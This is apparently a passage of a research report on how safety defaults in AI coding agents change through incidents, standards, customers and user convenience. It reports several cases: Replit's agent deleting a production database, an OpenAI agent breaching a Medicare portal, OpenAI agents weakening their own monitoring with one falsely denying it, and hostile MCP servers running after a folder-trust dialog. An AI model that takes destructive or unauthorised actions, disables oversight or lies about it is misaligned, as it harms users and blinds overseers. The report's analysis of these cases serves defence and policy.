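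Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said that his team had worked through the weekend. Tom's Hardware quotes him promising to separate development and production databases automatically to prevent a recurrence. He also promised better backups and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separation became standard for all new apps, and that developers had to move changes into the live database themselves. In 2026 Replit still documents separate databases, and it opens the live one in read-only mode for anyone browsing it.

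Replit's response is about the strongest evidence available that incidents change the companies that suffer them. The fix removed the agent's access to the live data instead of adding a warning, and it applied to new apps automatically. But according to heise, the rollout had already begun when Masad replied to Lemkin, so the incident may only have sped up a change Replit had already planned.

The effect on rivals is much harder to find. By 2026 Anthropic was using the deletion of rows from a production database as an example of level 7 on a ten-point scale of harm by agents. That shows a competitor taking this kind of accident seriously, but engineers feared it long before Replit's agent did it. Replit's remedy is also hard for rivals to copy. Replit can split its customers' databases because it hosts them, but an agent that runs on a developer's laptop works with whatever databases the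 developer has connected, so its maker can't split them.

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 tested the view on a larger set of incidents. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, Fortune, October 2026). In the case most serious for the public, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not hear of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was preparing tighter control of AI in response.

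The clearest reaction to the Medicare breach came from a government, and the delay limited what rivals could learn. Cursor and Anthropic both changed their approval defaults between May and August, before Australia knew about the breach, so it cannot explain those changes.

Some of the cases also gave engineers little to act on. In October OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied having done so. ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. When a developer can't explain an incident, companies across the industry may be alarmed but still not know which default to change. After the Replit deletion, by contrast, it was obvious which setting would have prevented it.

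### Narrow fixes, short memories and quiet disclosures

A company that responds to a disclosed flaw may fix only that flaw. Cursor's August update stopped the reported program from running but left Workspace Trust off, so other dangers that the setting exists to block remained. In autumn, Cursor itself was attacked. An intruder used exposed credentials to reach some of the company's internal data, then placed a malicious copy of another company's extension in Cursor's marketplace. As many as 5,000 users may have received it in about 11 hours. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* lists a broad response, including new credentials across its internal systems, tighter network restrictions at its suppliers and a rebuilt marketplace. Those measures closed the intruder's route. Workspace Trust, which applies to project folders, would not have stopped this attack, so even a serious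 breach gave Cursor no new reason to turn it on.

Defenders of the incident view can answer that narrow fixes accumulate and eventually lead to a broader change, as they did at Visual Studio Code. Zed built a general gate after only two reports. On this account, Cursor, which had published 33 security advisories by July 2026, has not yet reached the point at which another patch is more trouble than changing the default. That may be true, but it makes the view hard to refute, because defenders can say that any company that hasn't changed needs one more incident.

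People also forget the lessons of near misses, especially when products and teams are new. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told The Hacker News that Visual Studio Code does not have the Windows flaw and that Cursor introduced it after copying the editor. Another developer tool had fixed the same underlying weakness in 2020. A company that copies code gets the earlier team's repairs, but its engineers may never learn why the code is written that way. The blog post *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) describes another kind of flaw, which Visual Studio Code had closed in 2021 and which researchers found in seven coding agents in 2026. A post about the finding on a popular developers' forum drew one comment. A written standard can preserve such lessons for companies founded later.

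The objection about disclosure is harder to answer, because companies control much of what outsiders hear. In July 2026 the security firm Manifold told Cursor that its command-line agent could run a project's commands before asking whether the user trusted the project. Cursor fixed this within three days, then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*. Users who updated were safer, but if Manifold hadn't published the flaw itself, rivals would have had no reason to check their own agents.

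Quiet fixes of this kind make incidents look less influential than they are. Announced fixes make them look more influential, since Zed and Replit had good reason to publicise a problem alongside a repair that reflected well on them. The public record is therefore a poor guide to how often incidents change defaults, though a better one to how those changes happen.

Outsiders can make part of the public record harder for a company to control. Cursor described the practical risk of the Windows flaw as limited. Two days later, on 17 July, *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), a catalogue entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed the flaw with a severity of 8.7 out of 10. Such an entry gives customers a source to cite that the company did not write, though it does not oblige the company to change anything.

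### What it would take to move an industry

None of these incidents changed a default across the industry. The incidents that best prompted change within a company involved a particular setting, and someone there could see how to fix it while keeping the product usable. Rivals will follow only if they have the same weakness and a remedy that suits their own product. They only partly shared the weakness behind Replit's deletion, and mostly lacked a suitable remedy. Workspace trust meets both conditions for code editors, because they share the danger and can choose among four designs, from Visual Studio Code, Zed, IBM and Snowflake.

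Researchers can alarm several companies at once by testing many products for the same flaw, as Mindgard and Cymulate did, so that each company doesn't have to suffer its own incident first. But Cymulate's experience suggests that companies can easily set aside a report sent to several of them if nobody outside the security field is paying attention.

The missing factor may be pressure from customers. After Mindgard went public, a Cursor user wrote on the company's forum that their employer's security team had suspended use of the editor. In the post, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, the user explained that the team could not approve Cursor again based on press reports, and asked for an official statement naming the version that contained the fix. Cursor's first statement had not named a version, but the August update did.

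## The view that standards bodies and large customers are needed

A company that turns on an unpopular safeguard before its rivals do risks losing customers to them. Suppose a folder gate would annoy 5% of the customers of Larch, the invented coding agent, enough to make them switch to an agent without one. If every rival had the same gate, those customers would have little reason to switch, and Larch would lose almost none of them. Each company might therefore prefer a market where everyone has the gate to one where nobody does, and still leave its own gate off. Copying doesn't solve this problem, because one company has to go first. An outside party can solve it by requiring the same safeguard from every company on the same date.

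The company also escapes much of the harm. If a malicious project steals a developer's password to a customer database, the losses fall on the developer's employer and on the people in the database, who never chose the agent. Buyers could reward safer products, but few can measure safety. An expert body can measure it once for all of them.

On this view, voluntary copying should spread safeguards that help sales but stall on those that reduce them. The evidence so far roughly fits: automatic reviewers spread within months, but Cursor left Workspace Trust off despite repeated warnings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes technical guidance, describes a similar pattern in *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026. NIST says early users of agents have tended to put features and immediate value ahead of security, which it calls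 understandable because executives want to show a return on their AI spending.

### From a sentence in a standard to a setting in a product

A technical standard usually affects a product in four steps: drafting, conformance, procurement and audit. In drafting, a committee chooses the words, and small differences in wording can greatly change what the standard requires. "An agent must not start a project's MCP servers until the user trusts the project" specifies what an engineer has to build, while "Agents should open new projects safely" leaves that decision to the company.

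A conformance test turns that sentence into something a product can pass or fail. For example, a tester might open a project containing a hostile MCP server and see whether the server starts. Procurement then gives vendors a financial reason to pass. If a hospital group writes the test into its contract, Larch's maker cannot win the group's business until Larch passes. Finally, an outside auditor repeats the test on the version the hospital runs, because a September release can undo a protection that passed in March.

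Even if all four steps work, the default may not change for users outside the hospital. Larch's maker could turn the gate on for every user, or it could give the hospital's administrators a switch and leave the gate off for the public. The second option avoids losing customers who dislike the gate, so a company will probably choose it unless the standard or the contract specifies the default setting for new users.

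### The consent wording in the Model Context Protocol

MCP is a good test of this view because rival agents already share it and its specification directly covers a safety default. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tools section of the July 2026 revision, states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse the model's tool calls. It also recommends that applications show which tools the model can use, signal when it uses one, and ask the user to confirm operations.

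Internet standards have used the capitalized words "MUST" and "SHOULD" in a fixed sense since 1997. "MUST" marks an absolute requirement, while "SHOULD" lets an engineer depart from the recommendation for a good reason after weighing the consequences. The specification also lets each company design its own way for users to interact with tools. The first version of the protocol, Model Context Protocol (2024), has the same sentence about a human in the loop.

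The specification does contain some firm duties. MCP servers must check the inputs they receive, control access, limit how often an agent can call a tool, and clean up what they send back. Agents must distrust a server's labels for its own tools unless they trust the server. Otherwise, a malicious server could label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and an agent that skips permission prompts for read-only tools would run it without asking. But the rule doesn't oblige agents to ask anyone about an honestly labelled tool.

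Companies have used the freedom that the word "should" gives them. Visual Studio Code still asks the user for approval by default, while Claude Code and Cursor start most new users with an automatic reviewer. A company could argue that a user who can stop the agent at any moment still has the ability to deny a tool call, but the user has little time to do so if the call finishes in half a second.

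Other companies sell the approval controls that the specification only recommends. TrueFoundry, for example, offers a gateway that sits between agents and MCP servers and holds any call that matches an approval policy. It presents the gateway as a way for an organisation to impose its own rules where the protocol sets no approval process. This helps TrueFoundry's customers, but everyone else still has whatever default their agent came with.

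It is not clear that the specification should have said "must", because a strict rule could have preserved a dialog that many users had stopped reading. Anthropic would arguably have broken such a standard in 2026 by replacing prompts with auto mode, even though its own testing found that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than people did. A better rule might require review by a person or by something that performs at least as well, but someone would then have to run a shared test of reviewers.

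Anthropic created MCP and controlled it until December 2025, when it donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic set up the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The protocol's existing maintainers kept charge of technical decisions. The transfer gave rivals a shared place to tighten the consent wording for everyone at once, which supporters of this view say is needed. The revision that followed seven months later did not change the wording.

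### What NIST and OWASP have produced

Most of NIST's 2026 work on AI agents is still at the drafting stage. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information about agent security, a request that the trade publication CIO Dive linked to plans for technical guidelines and voluntary standards. In February, a separate NIST team published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It covers how organisations can identify agents, grant them permissions and trace their actions to a responsible person.

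The draft opens with questions for reviewers, including how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need. The rest outlines the project's scope, relevant standards and possible uses. Booth and colleagues list MCP among the standards they might use, and plan to finish the project with a practice guide based on examples built from commercial products. According to a conference listing for Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the paper received over 600 formal responses.

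While that project continues, NIST has published a series of blog posts. *Back to the Future* advises giving an agent short-lived credentials with narrow permissions instead of the user's own password. It also suggests running local agents in a sandbox. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

The August post also complicates the advice in MCP, because NIST warns that asking people to approve too many requests leads to "consent fatigue". Attackers exploit a similar weakness when they send login requests until the victim accepts one without thinking. NIST concedes that standards for this problem may not exist. A company can therefore cite MCP to justify keeping its approval prompts or NIST to justify replacing them.

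NIST's control overlays are the work most likely to end up in contracts. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines them as fully specified sets of security controls, adapted from a more general baseline. US federal agencies already use the underlying catalogue, SP 800-53, to secure their own systems, so an overlay for agents could give government buyers precise requirements for suppliers.

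NIST proposed the overlays in August 2025. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents were still only proposals on 20 October 2026. The only detailed outline available covered predictive AI. NIST announced a new name in the October update because an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

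NIST has also published two general documents. In September NIST (2026) finished guidelines on protecting tokens, the digital passes that let software use an account, but these are not specific to agents. In November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to reduce the damage, with comments open until 18 December. NIST intends the taxonomy to inform later standards.

The US government came closest to naming a default in October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, contains ten voluntary practices. One part advises organisations to limit agents' network access "via a strict allowlist where possible" and to send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent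 testing for frontier AI systems*, described it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests.

The maker of an ordinary coding agent could still reasonably think this advice was meant for someone else. The three agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and say only that the practices "may also apply" to those who deploy them. They were also concerned with agents that exceed their instructions on their own initiative. They classify a file leak caused by prompt injection as an instructed action, which falls outside their definition of a control incident. An allowlist would help with both problems, but the agencies argue for it only as a safeguard against agents acting on their own initiative.

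Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a broader approach in August, urging organisations to use sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for autonomous agents (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

OWASP, a non-profit organisation of software security practitioners, published its guidance earlier than any of these agencies. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced a list of the main risks in December 2025. The security company HUMAN Security explains that the list starts from two design principles, "least agency" and observability. Aikido, another security company, summarises least agency as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. Observability means being able to see what the agent is doing and why.

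Least agency gives a company a reason not to start new users in bypass mode, but it doesn't determine whether to use prompts, a reviewer or a sandbox. A developer who wants an agent to work overnight could say that the task needs a lot of autonomy. OWASP also recognises that asking people for approval has limits. One risk it lists, as the identity company Auth0 describes it, is that users blindly approve what an agent recommends, especially when the agent gives a convincing reason.

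| Guidance | Status in late 2026 | Binding on agent makers? | Default for coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP specification | Revised July 2026 | Conformance includes some firm duties, but consent is a "should" | Recommends asking users to confirm operations |
| NIST agent identity project | Draft concept paper and blog posts | No | None set |
| NIST overlays for agents | Proposed | No | None yet |
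| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Published October 2026 | No | Network allowlist where possible, mainly for training and evaluation |
| OWASP Top 10 for agents | Published December 2025 | No | A principle of minimum autonomy |

No maker of a major coding agent appears to have cited any of this guidance as its reason for changing a default. Zed credited vulnerability reports, while Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to how developers handle permission prompts. HUMAN Security, Aikido and Auth0 do cite OWASP, but they are security vendors explaining risks to potential customers. The guidance may still have some unacknowledged influence, since engineers read OWASP's lists and take the ideas from job to job. That would be the professional route in DiMaggio and Powell's theory, and it is hard to detect from release notes.

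### What a large customer can lock

A large customer, such as a bank with thousands of developers, can tell a supplier what it needs before signing a contract, without waiting for a standard. Usually it needs control over its own staff. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) reported in September that corporate security chiefs were adding guardrails to stop agents with excessive access from causing harm. As the title suggests, they also want to keep the productivity their employers are paying for, so they share some of the suppliers' reasons to avoid strict settings.

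Suppliers have responded with managed settings, which an administrator fixes for everyone in an organisation. GitHub already let administrators stop Copilot agents from skipping permission prompts, and in September 2026 it added managed sandbox policies, in public preview, for Copilot in JetBrains editors. An administrator can decide whether the sandbox is on, which files and network addresses agents can reach, and whether agents can use the Mac's password store. These restrictions override the developer's choices, and Copilot locks the affected controls. The release also includes a tool for checking whether a policy is in force on a particular machine.

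Within a firm, this is stronger than a default because it applies from the first launch and a developer in a hurry can't switch it off. The diagnostic tool also provides a simple kind of audit.

Developers see the sandbox settings only if their organisation has turned on preview features or set a policy on whether the sandbox runs. The September release therefore mainly raised protection for organisations with an administrator who knew about the settings and used them.

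Managed settings might reduce the pressure to improve the default for everyone. Once a bank can lock its own sandbox, it has little reason to complain about what a student or freelancer gets, so the customers with the most bargaining power stop pushing for a better default. However, business contracts can also pay for the engineering that a sandbox needs on each operating system. Turning it on for everyone then costs the company much less, although it may still annoy users.

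There is little evidence that pressure from large customers improves the defaults for everyone. Anthropic gave Enterprise customers extra time before auto mode became their default, while individuals got it at once. The employer that suspended its use of Cursor wanted Cursor to name the fixed version, and Cursor did so without turning on Workspace Trust. Both companies treated the needs of business customers as separate from the choice of defaults for new users.

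A large customer could ask for more by making the public default part of the contract. Governments have the best reason to do this because they are responsible for people outside their own offices. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make audits of leading AI companies part of public procurement, with particularly strong requirements for uses such as health and defence. Their proposal covers the companies' safety and security practices in general, but a purchasing clause could also cover a coding agent's default settings.

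### Late rules, interested authors and empty compliance

Critics of standards can argue that they take too long to write. Fourteen months after NIST proposed its overlays, it had not published a draft for agents. In less than half that time, Anthropic took auto mode from a limited preview to the default for most new users. A committee that had begun writing detailed rules for permission prompts in early 2026 would have finished after two leading products had moved away from such prompts.

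The delay matters less where the danger is stable. Opening a stranger's folder could run hostile code in 2021 and still could in 2026, so a rule written in 2021 would still have been useful five years later. Automatic reviewers are changing too fast for a rule to stay useful that long. Writing a rule early is also not enough. MCP's consent wording existed before these companies released their reviewers, but it didn't commit any of them to keeping prompts. No large buyer or auditor is known to have enforced it.

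Another objection is that incumbents write the rules. The people who understand agents best often work for companies that sell them, and NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* openly favours industry-led standards and has American dominance in the technology as one of its aims. The MCP specification is consistent with this objection. It sets several firm security duties for servers, which anyone can write, but only recommends that agents ask for confirmation, and the best-known agents come from large companies.

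An innocent explanation is that a server can check its inputs wherever it runs, while a confirmation prompt is useless if a firm runs an agent overnight with nobody at the screen. Anthropic also controlled the protocol alone when the consent wording was written, so a committee of rivals did not weaken it. Public consultation can limit the influence of incumbents. NIST's concept paper drew plenty of interest, though the total number of replies doesn't show how many came from companies that make agents.

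The hardest problem to solve is that a product can comply without protecting its users. Larch could ask users to confirm every operation with a box that reads "Allow this tool?" and gives no sign that the tool is about to send a password file to a stranger. The MCP specification recommends showing users the inputs to a tool, partly to prevent such leaks, but that is also a "should", not a requirement. Even an informative prompt fails if people approve it without reading it.

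Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits of AI companies could become "a checkbox exercise". They point out that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. They want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, and they want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

Default settings are much easier to audit than a whole company. A tester can install the latest release, change nothing, open a hostile project and record whether its code runs. A large buyer could automate this test and run it on every update. If Larch's maker turned folder trust off again in September, the hospital would find out before installing the new version. The test wouldn't show whether people read the prompts.

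## The view that convenience decides which defaults last

On this view, users decide which protections stay in force, although competitors, incidents and regulators influence which ones a product starts with. A standard can require a permission prompt, and an auditor can confirm that it appears, but a developer who is tired of the prompt can still approve without reading it, write a rule that answers it in advance, or turn on bypass mode.

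Every confirmation prompt interrupts the developer, but a developer who has never had an accident has never seen the benefit. The company gets similarly one-sided feedback, because users complain about prompts that delay their work but don't report the deletions that prompts prevent. If the company keeps an unpopular protection, some customers may leave and others may switch it off. In its strongest form, the view is that a default survives only if people can get their work done with it on.

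### When people leave a default alone

There is good evidence that people tend to keep the option they start with. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, the difference was about 27 percentage points.

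The effects varied widely around the average. Forty-six of the datasets showed a clear increase, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default backfired. Jachimowicz and colleagues considered three reasons why a default might work: people may take it as a recommendation, feel that they already have the default option, or want to avoid the effort of changing it. Two trained raters scored each study on all three. Studies that scored higher on the first two had larger effects, but the effort score made no detectable difference.

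That result casts some doubt on the convenience view, which depends on effort. But Jachimowicz and colleagues point out that the studies barely varied how hard it was to switch. They contrast this with Chile, where people could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when renewing their identity cards, but later needed a notarised statement.

In *Rethinking Nudge*, the legal scholars Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) distinguish the mechanical effort of opting out from the effort of learning enough to choose well. People stay with the default when opting out is laborious, but when learning enough is the hard part, some can end up opting out without understanding what they are giving up. Bypass mode fits the second case, because a developer can turn it on with one command-line flag but would find it much harder to work out what an unsupervised agent might do.

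On this view, a default lasts only when switching takes more effort than staying. An employee whose firm enrols them in a pension plan can stay in it without doing anything, but a developer who keeps permission prompts has to keep answering them. Answering 100 prompts a day at five seconds each would take more than eight minutes, while a rule that ends most of them takes less than a minute to write. Inertia is therefore unlikely to keep this developer answering prompts for long.

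### How developers get rid of prompts

Data from Claude Code suggest that many developers have done this calculation. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. But when Claude shows users a plan for a task, they reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people look more closely at plans. That is plausible, but a developer might also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

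Anthropic doesn't explain why approvals rose. As developers write rules for routine commands, they stop seeing prompts for them. The remaining prompts should involve riskier commands on average, which should lower the approval rate. The increase might mean that people were paying less attention, that newer models proposed fewer bad commands, or that Anthropic measured the two figures differently.

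Developers' settings are better evidence than their answers to prompts, because changing a setting takes deliberate effort. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users, which would mean nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave up most of the protection, or of those who wrote rules, which would mean about half did.

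Sixty-two percent of users had, at least once, used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Twenty-five percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turned off the prompts that Anthropic then shipped as the default. A few heavy users could account for many of those sessions, and some may have been working in a disposable container, where bypass mode is less dangerous.

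OpenAI describes similar behaviour among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues list three ways friction creates risk: users switch to Full Access mode, write rules that are too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. Besides the blanket rules for Python, they found a configuration file that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself in "--yolo" mode. An agent with that permission could use an unrestricted copy to do anything it was not allowed to do itself. They don't say how common each behaviour is. But OpenAI's employees know more about agents than most customers do, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main reason people write such rules.

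### What developers say about their habits

Company data show what people clicked but not why. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used themes from the interviews to design a survey. Of the 115 respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions. They could choose more than one answer: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of a faster tool.

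The respondents still cared about risk. About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 22.4% refuse to give the agent blanket permission and want it to ask each time. Because they were volunteers describing their own behaviour, the true level of attention is probably lower. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have become less careful.

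People who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions closely before approving them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

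People who knew about incidents weren't more careful either. Among respondents who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. News of incidents seems a poor way to make users pay attention to prompts, though incidents may still lead companies to change a default.

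### What goes wrong when protection gets in the way

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of AI agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agents, and 158 of them involve confirmed harm. The team developed its categories by hand from 100 reports, had an AI agent label all 290, and then checked the labels.

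Zhong and colleagues judged that problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompt had given too little information for the user to make a sensible decision. They also blamed rigid policies in 130 reports. Some of those policies allowed too much, while others blocked so much useful work that users switched them off. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

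These reports can't show how much riskier it is to work without prompts, because people don't post about sessions where nothing goes wrong. Problems with user review were also the least common of the three broad causes. The AI model's own mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the software around the model contributed to 218. More patience wouldn't have solved every problem with review, either. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the danger may be inside the script, which the prompt doesn't show.

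### Browser warnings that most people obeyed

If people always put convenience first, they would ignore any warning that blocks a page they want to visit. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested this on 25.4 million warnings, using data that Firefox and Chrome users had agreed to share. Malware warnings appear when a site may infect the computer, phishing warnings when it may trick the user into giving away private information, and SSL warnings when the browser can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the right site.

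| Warning | Firefox users who clicked through | Chrome users who clicked through |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings, even though each interrupted them more forcefully than a typical permission prompt does. Only the response to Chrome's SSL warning is consistent with the view that users click through everything.

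The number of clicks doesn't seem to explain why Chrome users got past SSL warnings more often than Firefox users did. Getting past an SSL warning took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox. But Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks and Firefox's took one, and Chrome users still got past those more often. Akhawe and Felt think people decide once, when they see the warning, and then click as many times as it takes.

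Repetition is a more promising explanation. By default, Firefox remembered when a user had made an exception for a site, while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit. This would raise Chrome's bypass rate even if people made the same choices, because each return visit counted again. Seeing the warning repeatedly may also have made users pay less attention to it. Chrome users bypassed the most common type of SSL error more often than the rarer types, and decided faster. Other differences also contributed. Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman, and Chrome didn't let users bypass SSL warnings on some important sites. Akhawe and Felt estimate that Chrome's restriction could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

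Accuracy probably also mattered. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, but a harmless site with badly configured security could easily trigger an SSL warning. A warning can therefore be very inconvenient and still work if it rarely appears without good reason. Permission prompts are more like Chrome's SSL warnings, since developers see them constantly and the action is usually harmless. That suggests companies could make the prompts more effective by showing them less often, as Codex does when it lets routine commands run inside a sandbox.

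### Microsoft blocks Office macros, then hesitates

Office macros are small programs stored inside documents, and attackers have long used them to install malware. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Word, Excel and three other Office programs would block macros by default in documents from the internet. On 6 July, after the block had begun to reach customers, a Microsoft employee wrote that "a rollback has started" because of feedback. The Hacker News (2022) reported that the employee also apologised that the company had not announced the reversal first. BornCity's *Microsoft does not want to block macros in Office by default after all* (2022) reproduces a message in which Microsoft told administrators it was working on improvements.

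Some users were furious when Microsoft blocked macros in Office. No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022) describes "a collective rage", although its author thought the policy was sound. TechSpot's *Microsoft reverses Office macro blocking, which raises security concerns* (2022) suggests that many of those who complained may not have known why their macros had stopped working.

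Security researchers, by contrast, were angry about the rollback. Computer Weekly (2022) collected their reactions, along with evidence that the block had already begun to change how attackers worked. In April, the security company Proofpoint had reported that the group behind Emotet, a large network of infected computers, was sending links to OneDrive files instead of documents with macros.

Microsoft soon said the rollback was temporary and would give it time to "enhance usability", according to Malwarebytes (2022). It resumed the block on 20 July, two weeks after the employee's comment. Sophos' *Office macro security* (2022) describes the pause as a chance for Microsoft to explain the change more clearly.

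The pause fits the convenience view, but the return is harder to fit with its strongest form, because Microsoft restored the default even though users had objected loudly. Supporters of the view could reply that the block survived because Microsoft made it easier to live with. That may be right, though Malwarebytes noted that the company had said little about its reasons. Microsoft also had an advantage over makers of coding agents, since a firm that disliked the block couldn't replace Office as easily as a developer can replace a coding agent.

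### What a 97% approval rate can't show

A high approval rate is weak evidence that people have stopped reading requests, because most of what they approve is probably safe. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten of them are dangerous. A developer who reads every request and makes no mistakes will approve 99% of them, only one percentage point less than a developer who reads nothing and lets all ten dangerous requests through.

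Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. OpenAI's automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, but Trębacz and colleagues found that it still approves about 99% of requests. Claude Code's users reject about 3% of prompts, a higher rate than the reviewer's. The two rates cover different actions, so they don't show that the users are more careful, but they do show that a high approval rate is compatible with close attention.

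To measure attention, researchers need to know what people do when a request is dangerous, which Anthropic tried to find out in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Without such a test, the best evidence for approval fatigue is blanket rules, sessions in bypass mode and developers' admissions that they have become less careful, and the 97% figure adds little to it.

The same uncertainty should make companies cautious about treating approvals as consent. Salerno and colleagues argue that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, and may not want the agent to take that action automatically in future. An agent that learns its permissions from past clicks could make a tired or rushed approval permanent.

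### Who decides that a default is too annoying

Companies can also use friction as an excuse to remove a protection that slows their product or costs them sales. Outsiders usually can't check whether users really won't tolerate the protection, because the company holds the usage data. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their evidence that users tire of prompts while promoting the automatic reviewers that replace those prompts. The independent surveys suggest that the fatigue is real, but they don't show that a reviewer is the right remedy.

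The company also creates much of the friction, because it decides how often the agent asks for permission, what each prompt shows and how easily users can bypass the prompts. Willis (2013) argues in *When Nudges Fail* that, without substantive regulation, a protective default is unlikely to work if firms have the motive and the means to move people out of it. The longer abstract on The Living Library gives the example of a US legal default for bank overdrafts, which banks could systematically undermine. It adds that the people who opt out may be those who would benefit most from keeping the default. The same could be true of bypass mode if the developers in the greatest hurry are also the least likely to have backups.

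Removing prompts also disadvantages the minority who read them. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. These users can still choose manual approval, and those who had already set their own default kept it when Anthropic made the switch in August. But a new user who would have read the prompts carefully may never learn that the option exists.

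A company that weakens a protection because it is inconvenient is more likely to be responding to a real problem, not making an excuse, if it first tried to make the protection less annoying. Visual Studio Code dropped its trust prompt but kept Restricted Mode, and Microsoft brought back the macro block after two weeks. Cursor's case for leaving Workspace Trust off is weaker, because other companies shipped less disruptive trust checks.

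There may be better designs that nobody has shipped. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them and interrupts only when the agent tries to open something sensitive. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as they did without it and needed the user less. It is a research prototype tested by its inventors, and it can't undo an email or a change to a remote database. But it removes many of the interruptions while leaving the final decision about files to a person. A company that says it must choose between endless prompts and no human approval should explain why something similar wouldn't work.

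## Whether a copied trust dialog still protects

By May 2026, four well-known command-line agents (Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI) all asked users whether they trusted a folder before starting work in it. The safeguard is a success in terms of adoption, since all four competitors turn it on at first launch, but whether it protects anyone depends on what happens after a developer presses Enter.

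For *TrustFall* (Utevsky, 2026), the security firm Adversa AI opened a hostile test project in all four agents. In each one, the project's MCP servers started as soon as the developer accepted the dialog. The agents differ only in what they show the developer beforehand. The servers run outside any sandbox, so they can read the developer's stored passwords and other projects as well as the opened folder. They also start before the AI model has done anything, so permission prompts for the agent's actions can't stop them.

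| Agent | Dialog mentions MCP servers? | Dialog lists them? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

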